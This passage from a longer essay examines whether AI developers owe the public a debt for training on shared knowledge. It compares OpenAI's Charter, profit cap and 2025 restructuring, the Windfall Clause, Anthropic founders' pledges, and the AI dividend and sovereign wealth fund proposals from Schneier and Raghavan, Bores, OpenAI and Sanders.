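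Furendal also sees an advantage in how voters would see ownership. People often resent taxes as the seizure of what somebody has earned, but they expect owners to receive dividends. A government could present workers who have lost their jobs to AI as part-owners of the technology that replaced them. That may be good politics, but its appeal to voters is not evidence that the workers own anything.

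### Writers, displaced workers and everyone else

The two differences that hold up best are the scale of the use and the competition that follows, and they matter most in combination. The search engine copied everything without replacing the writers, and the textbook author competes with thirty writers after paying for their books. A typical language model copies on the search engine's scale and also competes with the people whose work it copied, who had no chance to set a price. This gives writers, artists and programmers a complaint that lawyers' teachers do not have.

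This complaint is about terms, so money or consent can settle it, though perhaps not fairly. Huang and Siddarth expected stricter copyright to help large rights-holding organisations more than the people who did the work, because the organisations could change their standard contracts to acquire the training rights. Paying individuals for their data would favour those who spend the most time online. Either way, the chemistry textbook's copyright holder might earn something, but the farmer in Malawi would get nothing.

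Displaced workers have a claim under Paine's test even if they never wrote anything, and they would have the same claim if the machine that took their jobs had not been trained on any writing. Inherited knowledge is therefore no part of the reason for helping them, and the government could pay for the help out of any tax.

Extending the claim to everyone requires a further premise, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly concede. They ask whether fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands have really contributed to modern AI. One solution is to follow Paine and Steiner and suppose that all of humankind owns some of the natural resources used in AI. That would entitle an islander to a return on copper and energy, but not on text. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's practical solution is to pay everyone, because nobody can trace the individual contributions. This is sensible for a teacher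 in Peru, who has probably contributed something, but less convincing for a three-year-old, who certainly hasn't. For children, they rely instead on the need to invest in the people who will keep knowledge going.

Pope Leo XIV's case for a claim shared by everyone does not depend on what people contributed. *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 letter on AI to the Catholic Church, applies the universal destination of goods, the doctrine that the goods of the world are meant for all people. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, reports that paragraph 108 extends this doctrine to data, which it calls "the product of many contributors", and that the doctrine also covers algorithms, digital platforms, patents and technological infrastructure. The blogger metaarchivist explains in *Who Owns the Record?* that the letter accepts private property but makes it conditional on serving the common good.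 The letter says that data should not be owned only by private parties, and calls for creative ways of managing it "as a common or shared good".

On this view the farmer has a claim because she is a person, even though copying her neighbour's text took nothing from anyone. Vallentyne makes a similar secular suggestion, that people may hold their wealth subject to conditions from the start. But readers who do not already believe that goods are meant for everyone will want a reason, and the number of contributors is not one, since many people also contribute to a car. The doctrine also applies to drug patents and the search engine, so AI is an important example of it rather than a special case.

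Writers' claims may soon weaken while those of displaced workers grow stronger. As developers train models more through practice and on text they have bought, they rely less on what people posted for free, and the models become more useful to employers. A model that improves at programming by running and correcting its own programs gets less of its skill from the retired engineer's four thousand answers than one that only read them, and it can replace more programmers.

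## 2018 to 2026: what AI developers have promised, and what a debt would require

AI developers promised to share their gains several years before most of these arguments about AI appeared, and they gave other reasons. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit, published a Charter in 2018 that committed it to using its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It does not specify an amount or recipients.

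OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone the law binds to act for another's benefit, such as a trustee who manages a child's money. If the trustee steals the money, somebody can sue on the child's behalf, but a statement on a website doesn't give anyone the right to sue on humanity's behalf. The Charter also doesn't suggest that OpenAI had taken anything from humanity, and a promise to benefit people doesn't imply that the promiser took something from them.

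### A limit on what investors could earn

In 2019 OpenAI decided it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it set up a company that outsiders could invest in, but limited how much each of them could take out. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in (OpenAI, 2019), so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the limits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI said this would help ensure that most of the value it created benefited everyone.

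The cap worked much like Hobhouse's rule of rewarding the work first and leaving the rest to the public, and it had the same weakness, that the reward could be too generous. OpenAI thought a hundredfold return matched the risks and expected lower limits in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the LessWrong forum, explains that OpenAI negotiated the later limits with each investor. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times in ten years.

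The arrangement was more binding than the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's duty to the Charter first, even if they lost their money. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But OpenAI warned that it might change how the structure worked "as the world changes".

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, proposed a different kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). A developer would sign a contract to donate part of any extremely large profits, and would sign it before it had a serious prospect of earning them. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the idea at greater length in a report that OpenAI helped to fund. The illustrative donation schedule works like an income tax, but its brackets are based on a firm's yearly profits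 as a share of world output.

| Part of the firm's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| First 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| From 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| From 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

Take a firm whose profits equal 2 percent of world output, and suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year:

1. The firm's profits are $2.4 trillion.
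2. It gives away nothing from the first $120 billion.
3. It gives 1 percent of the next $1,080 billion, or $10.8 billion.
4. It gives 20 percent of the remaining $1,200 billion, or $240 billion.
5. The total is about $251 billion, which is roughly 10 percent of its profits and 0.209 percent of world output.

This would be by far the largest corporate donation in history, but it would come to only about $30 for each person alive. In 2020 only the Saudi state oil company had profits large enough to owe anything. Apple's profits, at 0.06 percent of world output, were too small.

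O'Keefe and colleagues had to show that directors could lawfully promise so much of their shareholders' money. They compared the promise to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them but may later be worth a great deal. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when it was a small company, and he made more than $5 billion on them in 2012 and 2013. American courts judge such decisions by what directors could reasonably expect at the time. The argument weakens as the windfall gets closer, because the expected cost of the promise rises. Developers therefore have the best legal case for signing early, when the public has the least reason to press them to.

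The public reasons for the clause were to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and prevent unrest. Companies would gain customers' goodwill, recruit more easily, and run less risk that governments would tax them heavily or seize their assets. These reasons would be just as good if developers had written their own training text. But the clause would be a real contract between the firm and a distributor, a separate body that would spend the money and could sue if the firm did not pay.

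Neither OpenAI's present structure nor Anthropic's includes such a schedule. Other companies have made statements without figures. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a few companies on the American West Coast. It also cites Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who wants the benefits "ideally" to reach all of humanity. Seger and colleagues come closer to the inheritance argument when they say that sharing profits would acknowledge the labour and creativity behind AI, including training data that took centuries of human effort to produce.

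### Altman's fund

Altman proposed a much larger transfer in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021). He expected AI to do more and more of the world's work, which would move income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He wanted the United States to set up an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would make equal payments to all adult citizens. Altman estimated that after ten years, 250 million adults would each receive about $13,500 a year.

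He justified the land tax in nearly the same way as Mill, by arguing that other people make an owner's land more valuable. He did not make the corresponding argument about language models, although he easily could have. His reasons for taxing companies in shares were mainly about incentives. Citizens who own shares want companies to succeed, and companies can hide profits, delay them or move them abroad.

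The essay committed OpenAI to nothing, because Congress would have had to pass the tax. OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund for Americans, which would also need the government to act.

### What replaced the cap

OpenAI removed the limits on investors' returns in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake now holds ordinary shares, which can rise in value without limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of them, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, which Fortune (2025) valued at $135 billion, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years.

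Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the old limits capped the combined payout to investors and staff at $500 billion.

| Total the company ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
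| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse if OpenAI reaches the wealth it hoped for in 2019. The warrant would reduce the difference in the last row, but OpenAI describes the addition only as "significant". The Foundation would lose most of what the old arrangement offered if transformative AI arrives, which is when a promise about it matters most.

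In return, the Foundation has assets that it can spend now. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks. Spending has started slowly. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Its holding was valued at $167 billion at the end of that year, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reported. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that $1 billion a year is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's assets. American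 law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent.

Not For Private Gain's larger concern is control. An earlier letter from the same campaign quotes the old company's operating agreement, which put the nonprofit's mission above everything else. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could have blocked the restructuring, and they obtained 20 concessions before letting it go ahead. One requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. No such rule covers prices, profits or dividends, where directors may weigh the mission against what shareholders want. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had argued that choosing the directors would not be enough to stop them from putting profit first.

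In 2026 OpenAI also suggested that AI companies give the US government 5 percent of their shares, as Deutscher (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. OpenAI has not said where its own 5 percent would come from. If it issued new shares, every holder's stake would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would fall from 26 percent to 24.7 percent. If the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 21 percent and the other investors would give up nothing. The Foundation, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, would then have given almost a fifth of its wealth to one government.

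### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported that month that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the economic disruption AI will bring, and that governments would eventually have to act as well. His statement comes closer to describing a duty than anything in OpenAI's Charter, but the duty falls on rich people in general, including a property developer who made the same fortune.

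Under the filing, the founders can give the shares away without losing control. One share, held through a company the founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters until the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. The trust could be a check on the founders, but its powers can be amended.

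The pledges cover only the founders' own wealth. If the seven founders together owned 10 percent of Anthropic, they would be giving away 8 percent, and the other shareholders would keep all of their shares. The founders also choose who receives the money. Unless they have signed binding agreements with particular charities, nobody can make them pay.

| Promise or proposal | Reason | Who benefits | Who decides on the spending | Who could enforce it |
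|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Its mission | Everyone | OpenAI | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Its mission | Everyone, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit and state attorneys general |
| Windfall Clause | Job losses, inequality, stability | Everyone, through a distributor | The distributor | The distributor |
| Altman's fund | Income moving from workers to owners | Adult US citizens | Each citizen | The US government |
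| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Its mission | Everyone, through grants | The Foundation's board | State attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | A duty of the wealthy | Whomever the founders choose | The founders | Nobody, without further agreements |

### The amount, if it were a debt

A debt, unlike a gift, requires an estimate of what the company used. Neither OpenAI's hundredfold cap on early investors' returns nor the 80 percent of their wealth that Anthropic's founders pledged to give away came from such an estimate. The cap reflected the risks those investors took, and the founders chose their percentage themselves. The estimate would depend on whether developers owe part of the cost of maintaining knowledge, a price for the text they used, or a share of their gains.

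A debt to the public could be smaller than what AI developers have promised to give. Replacing the text used to train DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $24 billion by Kandpal and Raffel's method. The OpenAI Foundation's holding in OpenAI was worth seven times that at the end of 2025. An AI company might prefer a court to find that it owes something, if the court also set the amount.

It matters just as much what the payment is a share of. A tenant owes rent even in a month when he loses his job, while a business partner who was promised half of the profits gets nothing in a bad year. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune reported that Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in those three months and an operating loss of $567 million. The results give very different answers for different pledges:

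- A pledge of 10 percent of operating profit would have paid nothing. It would have paid something for the previous quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit.
- A pledge of 10 percent of revenue would have paid $1.7 billion and left the company with an operating loss of about $2.3 billion.
- The Windfall Clause would have paid nothing, and not only because of the loss. At $17 billion a quarter, revenue comes to $68 billion a year. Even if all of this had been profit, it would still be well below the $120 billion at which payments begin.
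- A pledge of shares could have been worth billions. If investors value a company at $1 trillion, somebody who gives away 80 percent of a 1 percent stake gives $8 billion, even if the company is losing money that quarter.

The company also has much influence over its profits. Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which it had chosen to sign to grow. A developer can put off profits for years by spending the money on the next model, and people promised a share of the profits would have no say. Shares avoid this problem because their price already reflects the profits investors expect later, which is why Altman proposed collecting the tax in shares.

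But shares have a drawback too, because their owners want the company to be as profitable as possible. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to protect people from AI's risks, but nearly all of its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. An anti-smoking charity with its whole endowment in a cigarette company would be in a similar position. A charge on revenue avoids or weakens this conflict, but it takes money even from companies that have none to spare, and may keep small competitors out of the market.

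### The people to pay

A giver may choose who benefits, and so far givers have tended to favour their own country. Altman's fund would pay only Americans. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, the agreement with California requires the OpenAI Foundation to hold its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians, although the Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

If developers owe something for text and science that came from all over the world, most of the people they owe live abroad. The Foundation's entire $167 billion would pay each person in the world about $20 once. If it spent 5 percent a year, each would get about a dollar a year. Sending such small payments to eight billion people would use up much of the money, which is a practical reason to spend it on schools or vaccines instead, even if it belongs to everyone equally.

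The public seems to agree with the inheritance argument but not with the equal shares that follow from common ownership. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Asked why the benefits of AI should be shared, 46 percent chose the reason that AI rests on shared human knowledge, 32 percent chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent chose the use of their personal data without consent. Yet 64 percent wanted a global fund to start in the poorest regions, even where AI had not caused the poverty. At least a tenth of respondents must have both chosen the shared-knowledge reason and wanted to start in the poorest regions.

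A co-owner's share doesn't normally depend on how poor she is, but co-owners may agree to help the neediest first, and some respondents may have meant this. The survey is also weak evidence of what people worldwide think. Most participants were under 35 and lived in cities, and all had reliable internet access, which excluded people like the farmer in Malawi who has never been online.

### Control and enforcement

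Someone who owes you $100 can't settle the debt by giving $100 to a charity he likes. If developers owe the public money, the public or its representatives should decide how to spend it. The OpenAI Foundation's board decides how to spend the Foundation's money, and in September 2026 all but one of its members also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself. Its example is a project to help American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation contributed to the project, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to be paying with company money.

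Governments are the obvious representatives of the public, but many people don't want them to have the money. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 56 percent distrusted their own government to do what is right, and nearly half worried about corruption in the distribution of an AI fund. When asked about a worldwide fund, 69 percent preferred a large representative council to a small team of experts, although they wanted it to choose members mainly for their expertise. No such council exists. If AI developers owe the public a debt, the lack of anyone entitled to collect it doesn't cancel it, but it is a good excuse for not having paid yet.

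The history of the profit cap shows most clearly how a gift differs from a debt. In 2019 OpenAI promised its nonprofit everything above the cap, and in 2025 it replaced that promise with 26 percent of the shares. The Foundation's board approved the change and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over it, but none of the people who were supposed to benefit had a vote. If the money had been a debt, the creditors would have had to agree to take less. The attorneys general did act for the public, which is more than an ordinary company's promise would have required. But they are elected by voters in their own states and don't answer to people elsewhere, such as in Malawi.

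International law offers little help in enforcing a claim against AI developers. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone has the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". But as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh explain, people first understood such rights to impose duties on states, and it is unclear whether companies must fulfil those duties. Someone could therefore have a good moral claim against a developer but no court in which to bring it.

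OpenAI's later statements commit it to less than its 2018 Charter did. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's 2026 principles replace many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry. A company can revise a statement of principles whenever it likes, which it could not do with a debt.

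### Whether developers have already paid

Developers pay some taxes, give away some access and publish some models, and any of these might count toward a debt.

Taxes are the least convincing form of repayment. A company with an operating loss may owe little or no corporate income tax, although its employees pay income tax. Any tax it does pay goes mostly to one country. A supermarket chain also pays the same kinds of tax for the same roads and courts, so if developers owe something extra for their use of public text, ordinary taxes don't cover it. But if AI is not a special case, the supermarket also owes something for inherited knowledge, and a government could reasonably collect it from both companies through general taxes.

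Free or cheap access reaches more people, including many in poor countries. It is also a plausible way to return a benefit, because under indirect reciprocity a company can repay the dead by helping the living. But Seger and colleagues note that companies generally charge for their more powerful tools, and two billion people have no internet connection. Companies also often offer a free version to find paying customers. People still benefit from it, but the company can withdraw it as soon as it stops being good for business.

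Free access also does little to compensate the translators who lost work to models trained on their translations, though it might be a fair return to a shopkeeper who never wrote anything.

Open models come closest to a full repayment. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives the public something built from shared knowledge and can't take it back. If the debt is a duty to keep knowledge available to everyone, a company that does this has a strong argument that it owes nothing more. Publishing the parameters still does nothing for displaced translators, and people need expensive computers to run the largest models.

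Publication can also be dangerous. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software that people could also use to find new poisons. They suggest letting a few trusted users run such a program and then making the drugs available to everybody. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect a mixture of open models, free access, public services and international action to be necessary. A developer that keeps a model secret for good reasons can't reasonably claim credit for openness, so it owes more in other ways.

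### Whether developers are the right debtors

When OpenAI restructured, it committed to spend a further $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Converge Digest reported. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of the money that customers pay for AI therefore passes through the developers to cloud firms and chip makers. Customers also get much of the benefit, because a good model can be worth much more to them than it costs. This raises the question of why the developers should pay.

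One answer is that developers don't have to bear the cost of a charge on them. Suppose a developer can use an hour of a chip's time to sell $5 worth of answers, with $1 in other costs. Developers compete for a limited number of chips, so they bid the price up to $4 an hour. If a government then charges every developer 10 percent of its sales, or 50 cents, developers can afford to bid only $3.50. If the chips have no better use elsewhere, the price falls to $3.50 and the chips' owners bear the whole charge. In the same way, George's farmers, who bid their gains away to landowners, would pass part of their losses on to them too.

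This may not hold, for two reasons. If chip owners can rent to developers in a country without the charge, the price stays near $4, and developers who pay the charge have to raise their prices or give up. In the longer run, lower chip prices would lead manufacturers to make fewer chips, so users would bear part of the charge.

The answer also fails for voluntary promises. If a single developer promises 10 percent of its sales, the others keep bidding $4 an hour, so it has to pay the same price and its investors bear the cost of the promise. The objection about the wrong debtors is therefore much stronger against pledges than against a charge that applies to everyone. Signing up chip makers would help, but under the Windfall Clause, a chip maker with yearly profits of $200 billion would owe only 1 percent of the last $80 billion, or $800 million.

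### The case for promising anyway

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. They argue for a promise because it depends on persuading a few firms instead of winning elections, and because the money can cross borders. A tax on American companies would mostly pay for American programmes, whatever the training text contained, while OpenAI's Foundation can pay for a malaria vaccine without Congress's approval.

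A promise also avoids the disagreements that have persisted in the inheritance argument since Paine. A socialist may think the money already belonged to the public, and a libertarian may think it a generous gift from its rightful owners, but both can accept the payment. Even Nozick in his strictest period would not have objected to a company donating its profits with its shareholders' consent. A gift can also be larger than any debt a court would recognise. No theory considered so far implies that Anthropic's founders personally owe 80 percent of their shares.

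Promises may take the place of better arrangements, such as taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues list a lower risk of heavy taxation among the reasons for a firm to sign, and they suggest that the contract could release a firm if its taxes and donations together became too high. A government that held back from taxing a company because of its promise might then find, as OpenAI's beneficiaries did in 2025, that the company had changed the terms. Seger and colleagues also warn that philanthropy is an inconsistent way to redistribute wealth.

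Careful drafting could meet some of these requirements. A developer could sign a contract with an independent distributor, publish the payment formula, base it on shares or revenue as well as profit, and agree not to change the terms without the distributor's consent. The farmer in Malawi could then receive payments even if philosophers had not settled whether she was a creditor. If the company tried to cut the payments, the distributor could sue to stop it.

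## 2023 to 2026: proposals for public dividends and public ownership

A government can charge AI companies without waiting for them to promise anything. Since 2023, several Americans have proposed ways for their government to do this and pass the money on to the public. Most have given shared knowledge as at least part of the reason.

### A fee on every word

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan made the simplest proposal in July 2023. In *The AI Dividend*, published on Schneier on Security, they proposed that large technology companies pay a tenth of a cent for every word their models produce, with similar fees for images. Every few months, the US Commerce Department would divide all the money equally among the country's residents. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing. Companies that paid would receive a licence to train on public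 data, but copyright law would still apply if a model reproduced protected work.

Schneier and Raghavan expected each person to get a couple of hundred dollars a year. Paying 335 million people $200 each takes $67 billion. At a tenth of a cent per word, companies would have to produce 67 trillion words a year for American users, or about 550 a day for every resident. A reader of the blog pointed out that the fee was large. OpenAI then charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, from one of its cheaper models. The fee on those words would have been 75 cents, about 375 times the price, and customers would have bought far fewer words with the fee added. The fee would also fall most heavily on models that write out long reasoning before they answer, although they were trained on the same text as models that answer at once.

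Schneier and Raghavan tell readers that companies owe them profits for their data, which sounds like a claim about what people deserve, but they propose equal shares. Their reasons are practical: nobody can trace which writers are behind which words, and paying by the word would encourage people to post worthless text. These are good reasons not to pay by contribution, but they don't explain why a newborn in Ohio should get a full share while a retired engineer who posted four thousand answers gets nothing if he has moved to Canada.

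Several readers objected that the training text came from all over the world. Schneier and Raghavan had expected this objection and suggested that other countries could charge their own fees on AI used within their borders. That would work tolerably well for France or Japan but bring in very little for Malawi, because the revenue would depend on how much AI people buy, not on how much knowledge they or their ancestors supplied.

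### Paying only if the jobs go

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed another AI dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), the plan would fund cash payments, training, and government oversight of AI through a tax on tokens, public stakes in leading AI companies, and tax changes that would discourage investment in AI that reduces work. The payments would start only if AI displaced workers on a large scale, and Bores compared them to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

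Bores also wrote, in Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, that the wealth of AI companies comes from "our data, our ideas, our work". That is not a reason for insurance against job loss. If a company owes people for using their work, it owes them even if they all keep their jobs, whereas insurance payments should start when people lose work, even if the models learned everything by practice. The insurance argument is more convincing, but, like Paine's test, it supports paying the people who lost their jobs before anyone else. Bores did not get to take the plan to Congress because Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in June, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected.

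OpenAI had published its own ideas two weeks before Bores, in a 13-page paper. It proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses. OpenAI also wanted to shift taxes from wages to company profits, capital gains and automated labour. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and reports that more than 400 people and groups responded. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that critics saw the ideas as a cover for avoiding regulation.

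A fund that owned shares in every kind of business would suit the inheritance argument better than one that owned only AI companies, because farms, hospitals and paint companies depend on inherited knowledge too. But then there would be no reason for AI companies in particular to provide the starting money.

### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, relies on the argument from shared knowledge more heavily than any of the others. In a Senate speech on June 1, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), he called the accumulated knowledge of humanity a public resource "far more valuable than oil". He said that the owners of technology companies had stolen it and that it was time to reclaim it. Fortune reported that he later told reporters that every tweet, email and article people write is part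 of AI. That is an overstatement, since developers mostly collect public text and most emails are private.

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It would require large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in new shares that would give the government half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake in the company.

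The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The threshold is based on revenue, so a company above it would have to pay even if it loses money. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the government would take half of that part only.

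A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose the members from lists from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

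BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

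### Whether it comes to $1,000 each

Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The multiplication is right:

1. Half of the companies' shares would be worth $7 trillion, so the companies together are worth about $14 trillion.
2. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 percent of the fund's value, which is $350 billion.
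3. Divided among 342 million people, that is about $1,020 each.

The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) makes the payment twelve times too large.

The source of the $350 billion is much less clear. The bill does not allow the payouts to depend on selling shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount per share, so the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year. Many could not do this. If a company's shares cost 30 times its yearly profit, paying out all its profit would give shareholders only 3.3 percent of the shares' value. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. LPE Project, a website of left-wing legal scholars, favours a tax of this kind and suggests that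 the fund could regularly sell some of its shares or support government borrowing. Either would raise cash sooner than waiting for dividends, but selling shares would reduce the public's stake.

The $7 trillion estimate is also based on current share prices, before the tax. If investors thought government directors would put other goals ahead of profit, they would pay less for the shares, and the dividend would shrink in proportion.

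### How the proposals choose who pays and how much

| Proposal | Charge | Who would pay | Who would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Raghavan | $0.001 per word | Large technology companies, on AI used in the US | US residents, equally |
| Bores | A token tax, shares and tax changes | AI companies, and firms investing in AI that reduces work | Americans, if AI displaces workers |
| OpenAI | Money to start a fund | AI companies, in part | US citizens |
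| Sanders | Half of all shares, once | Companies with over $200 million in AI sales | People in the US, through cash or services |

None of these charges is based on an estimate of what public text contributes to a model. Shapley's rule comes closest to a derivation of Sanders's half. It would give public text half if the company were the only other indispensable contributor, but a third if the chip makers counted as well. Sanders's own reason was that half would give the government as many seats on each board as everyone else together, and so the power to block decisions that hurt the public. This is close to Furendal's political reason for public ownership, which does not depend on who wrote the training text.

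At the 2.5 percent a year that Altman proposed in 2021, a fund that kept all its shares would have needed about 27 years to own half.

Sanders's bill would also take shares from companies that did not use the text and miss some that did. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 implies that OpenAI was worth about $640 billion, and it would take more than twenty companies of that size to reach $14 trillion. Much of the money must therefore come from other firms, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. A maker of warehouse robots with $201 million in sales would hand over half of its shares even if it had never trained a model on public writing, while a drug company that relies on a century of published research would hand over nothing. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so an American company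 could train a similar model on just as much text without reaching the bill's threshold for AI models.

Sanders's choice of who should pay makes more sense if the aim is to tax economic rent, which tends to go to chip makers and cloud firms. Even then, taking half of a company's shares is crude, because the fraction is the same for a company with enormous rents as for one that barely earns back what its investors put in.

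All four proposals would pay only people in the United States. Sanders said in his speech that wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but an equal worldwide split of the $350 billion would give each person about $43 a year. Schneier and Raghavan would at least leave other countries free to collect on their own use of AI. Sanders's fund would own half of the profits that American companies make in India and Brazil but pay nothing to their customers there, whose writing is in the training data.

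Each scheme could be defended without the shared-knowledge argument. LPE Project supports a tax on AI shares because it would raise a lot of money and redistribute wealth. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, Amodei wrote that long-term income support for much of the workforce may become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. His argument depends only on need. Only the per-word fee would be much weaker without the appeal to shared knowledge, because Schneier and Raghavan present it as the price of a licence to use people's data.

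### Oil under Alaska

Schneier, Raghavan and Sanders all use the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Alaska set up the fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue, and has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Oil differs from knowledge mainly in that it gets used up and has a location. A royalty on Alaskan oil pays the owner for something that is gone, and saving the royalty gives later generations an income from it. Training a model on public text uses nothing up, so future generations don't need a fund to replace it. Oil's location explains why Alaska's dividend goes to Alaskans and not to Texans.

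Alaska owned its oil before anyone paid for it and could have refused to let companies drill. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this point against Sanders, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Alaska's and Norway's funds grew out of resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's argument depends on the public having owned humanity's accumulated knowledge in the same way, but he asserts this without arguing for it.

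Alaska's history supports equal payments. In 1980 the state tried to pay people more the longer they had lived there, partly to recognise what they had contributed. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down two years later in *Zobel v. Williams*, holding that a state may not distribute benefits according to residents' past contributions. Alaska then paid everyone the same. The dividend is therefore a part-owner's share rather than a reward, which fits the inheritance argument when it rests on common ownership.

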